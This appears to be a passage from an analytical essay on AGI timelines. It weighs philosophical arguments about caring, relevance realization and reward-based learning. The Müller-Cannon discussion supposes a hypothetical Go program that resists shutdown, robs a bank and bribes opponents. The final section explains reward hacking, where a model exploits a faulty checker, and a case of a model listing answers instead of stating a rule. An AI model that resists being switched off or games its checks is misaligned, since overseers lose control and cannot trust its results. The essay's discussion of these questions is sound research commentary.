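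Legg and Hutter do require the agent to have a goal. They allow that something without one might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would make no practical difference. Smith and Haugeland would not accept that receiving a reward signal amounts to caring. The formula does not settle that disagreement, because it puts no conditions on how the agent works inside. It also does not show that an indifferent agent could get a high score. If Haugeland was right about what it takes to follow a story, indifferent agents will do badly wherever reward depends on following stories, which will lower their scores.

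### Almost any goal

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. According to the thesis, a brilliant agent could have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal. "Almost" allows for a few exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent.

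The thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who infer from it the much stronger claim that an advanced AI is likely to have hostile goals. It also quotes Bostrom's remark that an artificial mind need not care at all about things a social species cares about, such as its reputation. This comes close to directly denying Haugeland's point about the rat, because if Bostrom is right, a mind could be highly intelligent without being able to feel embarrassed.

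But in one sense, paperclips do matter to Bostrom's paperclip maker, because it steers the world towards them and resists interference. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Mitchell quotes approvingly, said that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can answer that a robot needs only a goal that taking over would serve, whether or not it feels anything about that goal. So the two sides agree that an intelligent agent needs a goal, but disagree about whether having one without feeling anything about it is enough.

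### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who worry about AI use two different ideas of intelligence without noticing. They reconstruct the standard argument for catastrophic risk like this:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
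- So superintelligent AI is a risk to the existence of humanity.

"Superintelligent" in the first premise means far better than people in virtually every domain, and people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The second premise is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal that somebody has already set. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

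Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They also imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of the program that plays the board game Go. Supporters of the standard argument expect it to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but they don't expect it to conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see the relevance of bank robbery to Go would not also see the relevance of reflecting on its goals.

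The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but doubts that it would often change them. Suppose a paperclip-making machine wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it should nearly always keep making paperclips. It would change its goal if, for example, a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised it an enormous number of paperclips if it did.

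Häggström responds to the claim that AlphaGo+++ cannot reach certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a statement and concluding that it is true. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes them less likely to believe it. Similarly, if "better" means "wins more games of Go" to AlphaGo+++, it can consider the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, all else being equal, and reject it as false.

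That reply assumes that "better" has no meaning beyond the agent's own goal. Häggström recognizes this and says his argument fails only if three things are true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his case is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal. Müller and Cannon can point out that humans sometimes revise their deepest goals, but Häggström suggests this may show only that people are unsure what their goals are.

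Neither side's position gives much reason to expect AGI later, whichever is right about catastrophic risk. The general in the example judges what is worth doing when she decides which battles to fight, and a system that could not do this would struggle to replace a manager or a lead scientist. But she chooses battles to win the war, and she can choose very well without asking whether the war deserves to be won. And if intelligence does lead an agent to discover what truly matters and act on it, engineers would not need to make the system care about the right things first, because that would result from its intelligence.

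### Whether caring changes what a system can do

An argument that machines lack something can be about what they can do or about how we should describe what they do. John Searle's Chinese room argument is only about the description. Searle imagined following English instructions to write answers in Chinese that looked fluent, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that a program's answers could be perfect and the machine would still understand nothing. We can't infer an AGI timeline from this, because the argument is compatible with a machine doing everything a Chinese speaker does in writing.

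Haugeland's 1979 argument is more useful to a forecaster because it predicts failures. By his test, quoted in Lancaster University's notes, a machine understands a text if the text lets it answer the questions competent people could answer. In the 2006 interview, Haugeland dismissed Searle's argument as beside the point and emphasized that the language programs of the time had failed.

Language models have since passed most of the tests in the essay. Lemelin, who defends Haugeland, reports that ChatGPT correctly identified the raincoat as the wet thing and explained why. Researchers had used such sentences to build the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test. Leading critics of AI's common sense, including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, now accept that language models have beaten it. Lemelin grants that the models' writing is often indistinguishable from a person's, and sees no sign of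 a limit in principle on what they can produce.

The raincoat sentence tests common sense, so on its own it is weak evidence about embarrassment. But Haugeland thought ordinary conversation was full of things that only a being with something at stake could follow. If so, machines that don't care about anything should constantly fail at it, and they don't. Lemelin and Mitchell both deny that the machines have begun to care. The more likely explanation is that a system can learn how embarrassment works, and which words describe it, from the great deal people have written about it, without ever having been embarrassed.

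Lemelin gives up the prediction in order to keep the conclusion that machines do not understand. On this reading, caring changes what kind of ability understanding is, rather than being an extra part that one could add to a language model. A person and a machine that produce the same translation are therefore not doing the same thing. Lemelin rejects the familiar comparison between machines that understand and aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. That may be right as philosophy, but a forecaster of AGI mostly needs to know what a machine will be able to do. Aaron Sloman argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand*, in the 1980s, that disputes about whether machines "really" understand are disputes about definitions, though an ethical question remains.

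Haugeland's claim about science has not had the same outcome. A researcher who ignored every awkward result would do bad research, and so would a machine. This matters for definitions such as Bennett's, which define AGI as an artificial scientist. Yet the work itself requires certain behaviour: noticing that a result conflicts with the theory, following it up when nobody has asked, and dropping an approach that has stopped working. People do these things partly because they care, but the indifferent consultant shows that they can do some of them for other reasons. If AI systems turn out to be bad at them, poor training would be as good an explanation as indifference. Showing that indifference is the better explanation would require evidence that the weakness persists across many kinds of training and shrinks only when a system has something of its own at stake.

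Smith's argument tells us even less about when AGI will arrive, because he granted that reckoning systems could do so much. He feared that people would rely on these systems in situations that called for judgment, but people will be tempted to do so only if the systems seem to do the work well. This is a serious worry for anyone deciding whether a machine should sentence a prisoner or run a hospital ward, since we may want whoever does those jobs to be able to take responsibility for their decisions. It could slow the use of AI in such jobs without slowing the arrival of systems that can do them.

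Some intellectual work might still require caring. If so, AGI could be delayed for a very long time, especially if only living things can have anything at stake, as some biologists and philosophers argue. Suppose a forecaster would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if caring were unnecessary, and a 5% chance if it were necessary. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that caring is necessary, the overall estimate should be 45.5%. A forecaster who thinks caring determines only whether a machine deserves to be called genuinely intelligent should stay at 50%.

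## Is picking out what is relevant beyond any algorithm?

Dreyfus criticized programs with hand-written rules, and systems that learn escape much of that criticism. Jaeger, Riedl, John Vervaeke and two colleagues argue more broadly in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that living things, even bacteria, pick out what is relevant in a way that no algorithm can fully reproduce. This claim covers trained neural networks as well as chess programs, because both run on algorithms, which are finite procedures that a computer can carry out step by step.

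### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger and colleagues use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between *small worlds* and *large worlds*. In a small world, every problem is well defined. Chess is one, because the rules fix the possible positions, the legal moves and what counts as winning. In a large world, clues are scarce and ambiguous, and nobody has listed everything that might matter.

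The analyst at the linen company enters a large world when her manager asks why two hospitals left. The reason might be the price, a rude driver, or something nobody thought to record. Before she can analyze anything, she has to turn the vague question into one she can answer. Vervaeke calls this relevance realization. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* that explaining it is a problem throughout cognitive science.

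According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms pick out what is relevant through *opponent processing*. They play competing strategies against each other, such as looking for something new and exploiting what they have already found, and shift their effort as one or the other works better. Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance with evolutionary fitness because whether a fact is relevant depends on the situation, much as whether a trait makes an animal fit depends on the environment.

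In a lecture that Lesser transcribes in *15 • The Relevance Problem*, Vervaeke concludes that there can be no scientific theory of relevant things because, like events that happen on Tuesdays, they have nothing else in common for a science to study. In a later lecture, *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he adds that there can still be a theory of how creatures realize relevance, just as Darwin explained how organisms come to fit a changing environment.

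This is a good reason not to look for a formula for relevance. But a program without such a formula can still try strategies and keep the ones that work, much as natural selection works without a definition of fitness. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe Vervaeke's earlier account of opponent processing as computational. A student thesis from Utrecht University, *Relevance Realization as a Solution to the Frame Problem*, uses the theory as a checklist for designing AGI and ranks four existing designs by how well they meet it. The argument that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant therefore needs further premises.

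### The argument from living things

Jaeger and colleagues take those premises from biology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has to work out what is relevant before it can solve a problem. If it does this by searching, it must first decide where to search, which is another problem of relevance, and so on without end.
2. Organisms can realize relevance because they have goals of their own. A living cell continually makes and repairs its own parts, and its most basic goal is to keep doing so.
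3. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it define one another in a circle.
4. Nobody can fully formalize such a circular organization, that is, capture it in symbols and rules laid down in advance.
5. So no algorithm realizes relevance.

The third step uses the idea of an *affordance*, something the surroundings offer to an agent with a particular goal. An open door offers a way through. Suppose a bacterium meets a rising concentration of sugar in the same place as a toxin. It "commits", without awareness, to approaching or avoiding, and its movement changes what is within reach and therefore which goals and actions make sense next. Over evolutionary time, new possibilities appear. When two simple organisms merged to form the first complex cells, their descendants could behave in ways that neither could before. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that nobody could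 have listed these possibilities beforehand.

The regress in step 1, like the one Dreyfus described, ends wherever a mechanism responds to certain features without first choosing them. The bacterium has such a mechanism. Jaeger and colleagues write that it swims towards sugar out of a habit that evolved through countless generations of trial and error, and they count this as basic relevance realization. Training also uses trial and error to make a network respond to some features and not others. If an evolved habit can end the regress, it is hard to see why a trained one could not.

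They reply that reinforcement learning works only in a small world, because somebody outside the system supplies the target and the system has no motivation of its own. In their view, real motivation comes from being able to die. This is a claim about whether the system cares, and it does not show that the system will misjudge relevance. By their own account, a feature's relevance depends on a goal and on how the situation helps or hinders that goal. The contract was relevant to the analyst's goal even though her manager had set that goal.

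### Can a computer simulate a system that makes itself?

Step 4 draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described an organism with three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

A is the material and energy the organism takes in. The function f is its metabolism, including the enzymes that drive its chemical reactions, and B is what the metabolism produces. Enzymes don't last, so the organism needs a repair function, Φ, which makes new f out of B. Something must also make Φ, and something must make that, apparently without end. Rosen ended the series by having B, which the organism already produces, make Φ.

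Everything that makes a part of the system is now itself made by something inside the system. Rosen called this *closure to efficient causation*, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about, as a sculptor does a statue. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) report in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that biologists do not dispute that organisms are closed in this way. The dispute is about Rosen's further claim that no computer could simulate such a system. He argued that a program would have to separate the different roles of each part, which would lead to an infinite regress.

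Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, solved the equations in the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s that can express everything a computer can compute. In this language, the same expression can be a function, an input or a result. Writing fA for "f applied to A", the solution goes like this:

- The first equation says that B is fA.
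- Substituting this into the third gives Φ = (fA)f.
- Substituting both into the second gives f = ((fA)f)(fA).

The last line defines f in terms of itself. Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equations then require an f such that f = G(f). The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that produces such an f for any G, because YG = G(YG). So f is YG, and B and Φ follow from f.

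The solution is a short, finite program. It may loop forever when run, but programmers routinely use such loops. Mossio and colleagues suggest a simulation of three programs, each of which writes the next.

Some of Rosen's defenders had argued that no algorithm can deal with the equations because they are *impredicative*, meaning that they define something by referring to a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues answered that Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative. They also pointed to System F, an impredicative formal system whose functions computers can compute. Two of the defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable.

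Mossio and colleagues do not present their solution as a realistic cell. They also suspect that life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic processes that a step-by-step simulation cannot follow, but they acknowledge that nobody has a full formal argument for this.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, also objects to Rosen's proof, but on separate grounds. The proof assumes that one can model living systems without referring to time or to what the systems are made of. Enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity of living bodies, reject both assumptions, although some of them rely on the proof.

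In a footnote, Jaeger and colleagues accept that lambda calculus can simulate Rosen's system. They agree that Rosen's claim seems to miss the point, because "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". They say the parts of a real cell physically build one another, and none can start working until the others are there, whereas a program only calculates with symbols that stand for those parts.

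That is a real difference between a cell and a program, but the reply means giving up the part of the argument that came closest to a mathematical proof. Much of what remains is a comparison with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether we should be surprised that the world cannot be completely formalized either. Perhaps we shouldn't be, but Gödel proved his theorems about precisely defined systems, and nobody has defined a large world precisely enough to prove anything similar about it.

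Sympathetic researchers disagree about what follows from closure. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, model a refined version of Rosen's systems as groups of simple machines that exchange messages. Their basic machine counts how often each catalyst has worked and stops at a set limit, which any ordinary computer could do. Yet they call the processes of life "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what an ordinary computer can compute.

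### A related argument about the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (August 2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (not the Brian Cantwell Smith who wrote about judgment) reached a similar conclusion without relying on relevance. According to Rapaport's summary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. They also argue that the brain is a complex system, and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to predict their behavior. They conclude that AGI is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is.

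Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, points out that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that no method could ever do it. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first. They appeal to the authority of eminent physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. They offer no proof comparable to Alan Turing's, which showed that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. They also don't identify any law that AGI would break, in the way that a perpetual motion machine would break known laws of physics.

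Rapaport also denies that AGI needs a perfect model of the brain. People get by with incomplete models of the world, and more complete ones would overwhelm them with detail. Rapaport cites the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who does not need a description of every atom of gas in the balloon. Similarly, a self-driving car does not have to be provably safe to drive better than a person.

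Landgrebe and Smith made a testable claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book came out. Rapaport observes that ChatGPT arguably does respond in this way, though he denies that it understands what it is saying. This shows how risky it is to infer that a machine will not be able to do a task because the task is complex, though it does not refute the whole book.

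In *Intelligence. And what computers still can’t do*, a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) endorse a definition by the philosopher Max Scheler. He held that an organism is intelligent if it responds appropriately, suddenly and without trial and error to a situation that is new to it and to its species. Researchers can also test machines for this behaviour.

### What "not fully captured" leaves open

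Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, but claim that it can never capture the whole process. This could be true without limiting what a machine achieves, because a machine can do a job as well as a person without copying everything that happens inside the person. A simulated cell produces no real enzymes, but if a program simulates an analyst choosing three files and names the right three, the manager still gets the right files. Rapaport argues more generally that an imitation of information processing can be real information processing.

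So the argument also needs the premise that whatever the algorithm leaves out is necessary for good performance. Jaeger and colleagues seem to assume this when they call the hope of building algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream". Their reason is that algorithms exist only in small worlds.

In one sense, a language model does operate in a small world, because its developers fix the list of text fragments it can read and write, the size of the network and the rule for adjusting it. Jaeger and colleagues say that learning without labelled examples does not change this, and that a program with several ways of framing a problem still has a single, larger frame.

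But a world can be fixed in advance and still contain almost any problem. A model that uses 50,000 different text fragments can form roughly as many 1,000-fragment texts as a 1 followed by 4,700 zeros, including nearly every question a manager could ask an analyst in a page or two. Fixing the fragments does not determine which facts matter to any of these questions. People also have fixed ingredients, such as the kinds of cell in their eyes and ears, and they still cope with a large world.

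Wheeler's worry about unfamiliar contexts remains, since a network may fail on problems too unlike those it was trained on. But we need experiments to find out how often such failures happen and whether better training reduces them.

### What would count against the claim

No test of performance could refute the claim that algorithms never capture relevance realization completely, because its defenders can call any success mimicry. The claim that algorithms cannot act like people in a large world is easier to test. Researchers could give a digital system vague problems in many unfamiliar settings, without telling it which features matter, and change the circumstances while it works. If it consistently picked out what was relevant about as well as capable people over several months, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If systems kept failing in new settings however broadly developers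 trained them, the claim would become more plausible, although a flaw in current training methods could also explain the failures.

If the strong claim is true, AGI will never run on a digital computer, however much data or computing power is available. AGI might still be built from something that makes and maintains itself as a cell does. A forecaster should therefore account for the claim by moving some probability to "never", rather than by adding years to a timeline. Suppose someone gives AGI on digital computers a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2100, assuming that the claim is false. If they then give the claim a 5% chance of being true, the figures fall to 57% and 85.5%. An ordinary delay would lower the first figure much more than the second, because most of the probability lost by 2040 would move to the years between 2040 and 2100.

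## Can reward teach a system what matters?

Jaeger and colleagues dismissed reinforcement learning because somebody outside the system supplies its target. Several people who developed reinforcement learning think that the target is almost all anyone needs to supply, because a system that pursues a reward in a complicated enough world will work out for itself what is important.

### How a reward gives value to earlier steps

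A reward measures immediate progress towards a goal, but most useful actions earn nothing at the time: opening the right contract does not fix an invoice. The system therefore has to maximize the total of its future rewards. Designers usually make distant rewards count for less, which they call discounting, so the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Even this number expresses a view about what matters. If γ is 0.9, a delay of fifty steps removes more than 99% of a reward's value. If γ is 0.99, the same delay removes about 40%.

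A *value function* is a learned estimate of this total from a given situation. A system can learn one by *temporal-difference learning*, which uses each estimate to correct the one before it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for situation s, r is the reward on leaving it, and s′ is the next situation. The square brackets contain the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one made a step later. The learning rate, α (alpha), is the share of that difference the system adds to its estimate.

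Suppose a program corrects invoices for the linen company and always passes through three situations. In A it has opened the customer's contract, in B it has found a price that differs from the contract, and in C it has corrected the price. After C, the program receives a reward of 1 for the correct invoice, and the episode ends. Every value starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

In the first episode, A and B stay at 0, because neither earns a reward and the situation after each still has a value of 0. C rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second episode, the situation after B now has a value of 0.5, so B rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. A starts to rise in the third episode.

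| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The values stop changing when the term in square brackets is zero. This happens when C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the program can also open the staff holiday calendar, but doing so never leads to a corrected invoice, the calendar's value stays at 0 and the program learns to open the contract instead. It has learned what is relevant to its goal without anyone telling it that the contract mattered. No program could learn a separate value for every situation it might meet in forty thousand files, so practical systems use a neural network to estimate values. Learning from one contract then changes the network's estimates for similar ones.

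Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, thinks the same process works for much longer projects. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he compares starting a company to playing chess. When a chess player captures a piece, the player's estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Similarly, a founder who may wait ten years for a payoff can learn from each sign that the payoff has become more likely.

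But in the invoice example, no value changed until the program had received a real reward. A chess program can play millions of games, whereas a founder starts a few companies at most. Most of the founder's sense of what counts as progress must come from something other than the results of those companies.

### The argument that reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel that minimizes its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. It does not need a separate goal for each ability, because its environment makes them all useful for getting food.

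The main evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero's only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it learned all these skills together, including openings new to human players.

Somebody could write a reward for any behaviour, so saying that an intelligent creature maximizes *some* reward explains little. Silver and colleagues accept this and make the stronger claim that many simple rewards would produce intelligence even though nobody designed them to. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and build a corporation.

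Such an agent would, in a sense, judge what is worth doing. It would have to decide whether to spend the next year on quarrying or on its corporation, much as the analyst decides between automating the invoicing and finding out why two hospitals left. But nothing in its reward could lead it to ask whether pebbles deserve the effort. Silver and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw since, like Bostrom, they think the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal" to the goal.

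TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complained that the paper was too vague to mean much and repeated its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. This is partly fair, since the practical evidence came from board games, video games and robots that grasp objects, and Silver and colleagues themselves call the step from there to general intelligence a conjecture. They also give no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. That omission matters more to a forecaster than the vagueness, because a method that works eventually is compatible with any timeline.

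### One number for many aims

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues agree that reward can drive intelligence but object to reducing reward to a single number. Animals balance hunger against pain and companionship, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time against energy use and the risk of hurting someone.

Designers usually deal with this by choosing weights. For example, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for AI agents that search for information. Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1 for its answer, plus 0.25 times a score between 0 and 1 for finding useful material. A perfect answer therefore always scores higher than a worthless one, even if the worthless one came from a better search. Before training began, the designers, not the agent, decided that answers matter four times as much as searching.

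Adding up weighted scores can also rule out sensible compromises. Suppose the linen company rates three washing plans out of ten for cleanliness and for speed. The careful plan gets 10 and 0, the fast plan gets 0 and 10, and the balanced plan gets 4 and 4. With weights of one half each, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. Shifting weight toward either score lifts the careful plan or the fast plan above 5 and leaves the balanced plan at 4, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan, even though it is the only one a hospital could accept.

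This is a problem with weighted sums rather than with single numbers. If the designer scores each plan by the lower of its two ratings, the balanced plan wins 4 to 0. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single number can represent a strict priority, such as a rule that any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. That is true if safety and speed can both vary by arbitrarily small amounts. But if both are whole numbers and speed runs from 0 to 10, multiplying safety by 11 and adding speed gives the right ranking.

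Their point about changing priorities is harder to answer. An agent that has only ever received a total reward doesn't know its components, so it has no basis for adapting when their weights change. An agent that receives a separate score for each component can learn about all of them at once and switch quickly. This matters for AGI because a system that is supposed to do most intellectual work will get new priorities constantly. But it is a reason to design rewards differently, and it doesn't show that rewards can't work.

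### Whoever writes the reward has already decided

Vamplew and colleagues also complain that *Reward is enough* gives no guidance on which reward to use. They argue that an AGI's ethics and general goals can come only from people, who disagree about both. If so, the reward does not teach the system what ultimately matters, because somebody had to decide that before writing the reward.

Suppose the analyst's manager replaces her with an AI system and rewards it for quarterly profit. The system may become excellent at choosing projects that raise quarterly profit. If those projects annoy the hospitals so much that they leave two years later, the reward the system received for choosing them will not have reflected that loss. The manager had to do the difficult part of the judgement, which was turning what is good for the company into a measurement.

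People did not choose their basic drives either. Vamplew and colleagues describe how evolution optimized for reproduction and produced creatures that want food, friendship and freedom from pain. If getting basic drives from outside ruled out judging what is worth doing, no human could do it. A system trained on rewards may therefore still have judgement. The objection shows only that this judgement can be no better than the reward allows, and that for open-ended work somebody has to find a reward that is good enough.

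Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest how a system might do part of this itself. They criticize rewards based on human "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action looks good before seeing its results. A system trained this way cannot discover good strategies that the expert underrates, because it learns to avoid them. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which are based on measured consequences, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

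They propose a second neural network that selects from these measurements and turns them into a reward suited to the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. It would then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user was. This way, a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from experience.

A system like this would learn something about what matters, since it would find out which measurements correlate with user satisfaction. But the designers would still have chosen satisfaction as the final standard, and a system can satisfy people by misleading them.

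Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but did not extend to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. They thought it would soon do so, partly because of AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more. However, a program can check a formal proof exactly, so AlphaProof is good evidence of what reward can do on closed problems but weak evidence that anyone has extended it to open-ended ones.

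### Whether language models have goals

Sutton doubts that large language models are a good place to start. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models have none. He argued that they learn what a person would say, and that nothing in that process makes one reply right and another wrong. When Patel suggested that their goal was to predict the next fragment of text, Sutton replied that this did not count because it does not change the world.

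Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said seemed to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton partly agreed that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof, and that its trainers in some way give it that goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case because it resembles planning, whereas a system can learn about the physical world only by acting and seeing what happens.

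Sutton's argument is therefore about pretraining and applies much less to models that developers have trained further with rewards. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that models' coding skills rely increasingly on running code and seeing the result, which is learning from the consequences of actions. A better version of Sutton's complaint is that these models stop learning once training ends, so they can't find out what matters to a particular company by working there. That would be a serious weakness in an analyst, but a model with this weakness could still have goals.

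When Patel asked what reward a general learning system should have, Sutton said the reward function was "arbitrary". A chess player's reward is winning, and a squirrel's might be getting nuts. Like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, this view leaves the choice of goals to somebody else.

### Emotions as a value function

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, the OpenAI co-founder described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may be part of a value function that evolution built into people, which tells them roughly how well things are going.

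The case fits the distinction between reasoning and judgement of worth, since the man apparently kept his ability to reason but lost much of his ability to judge what matters. It is weak evidence about machines, because Sutskever was recalling a single case from his reading, and damage to a brain that relies on emotion does not show what a system built differently would need. The comparison even suggests that a machine could do without feelings, if emotions contribute to decisions an estimate that a network could learn to make.

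Sutskever said that value functions did not yet play a prominent role in training language models. In the simplest training method, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the training program then uses one final score to adjust every step. If the model spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach, it learns nothing from them until it submits an answer. A good value function could detect that the approach was hopeless, so the model could learn immediately not to try it again.

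Patel mentioned that, according to the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, there are so many possible paths that it is hard to learn what a half-finished solution is worth. Sutskever expected researchers to overcome this difficulty. He also said that a system can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. If he is right, the lack of a value function delays AGI but does not prevent it. He considered it a more fundamental weakness that models apply what they have learned to new situations far less well than people do.

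### When the value function disagrees with the reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain uses rewards, points out in *Reward Function Design* that a value function can conflict with the reward it comes from. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though it would produce a large reward in the brain. Because they have never taken it, their value function still rates the idea as bad, and they act on that rating. A system's learned priorities can therefore differ from anything its designers wrote down. This weakens the claim that the choice of reward determines everything, but it also gives designers less control and does not make the system's priorities any wiser.

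Byrnes also argues that human brains use a kind of reward that AI systems mostly lack. Nearly all rewards in AI depend on visible behaviour and its results, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. People can receive a reward merely by thinking. If you realize that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased, although nothing around you has changed. Byrnes thinks that compassion, pride and the wish to follow norms depend on rewards that respond to thoughts.

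If so, reward did teach people to care about one another, and in principle engineers could copy the method. But Byrnes does not claim to know the human reward function, and is trying to persuade more researchers to work on identifying it.

### Paying a system to be curious

People often investigate things without being asked. Designers have tried to produce similar behaviour by adding a reward for curiosity, which is useful when the main reward is so rare that a system would hardly ever find it by chance. Sutton also thinks that part of an agent's reward should be for understanding its surroundings better.

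A simple version rewards novelty. The system might receive 1/√n for its nth visit to a situation, so 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. Another version rewards surprise, measured by the error in the system's prediction of what will happen next. A well-known flaw of this version is that a screen showing random noise stays surprising forever, so a curious agent may keep watching it. Rewarding *improvement* in the predictions avoids this, because predictions of random noise can't improve.

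These rewards give a system a kind of interest when it has no task, but they don't distinguish important unknowns from trivial ones. With a large enough novelty reward, a program at the linen company would open all forty thousand files. A scientist who counted the grains of sand on one beach after another would also keep learning new facts. Good researchers are curious mainly about questions whose answers would change something else, and to reward that kind of curiosity, a designer has to find a way to measure it.

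### Why rewards work best where checking is easy

Rewards that a program can compute by checking the result have driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, partly because the checks are fast. If a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn a skill and each takes one second to test, a single computer can check them all in under three hours. If each attempt is a three-month project, making them one after another takes 2,500 years. A company could run many of these projects at once, but not thousands.

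The accuracy of the reward also matters. A correct proof passes the check every time, but a well-chosen project can fail because a customer goes bankrupt. Developers can replace the slow, noisy result with a quick substitute, such as the opinion of a human expert or another AI model, or the number of citations a research idea attracts. The system then learns what scores well on the substitute.

Even in programming, a checker that runs only a few visible tests can reward code that does not do what its users intended, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out. When a system learns to raise its reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly and a faulty checker also accepts 10 of its wrong answers, for a total reward of 70. After more training, the model answers only 50 correctly, but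 its reward rises to 95 because the checker now accepts 45 wrong answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a simple case in which models should have stated a general rule but often listed the correct label for each example instead.

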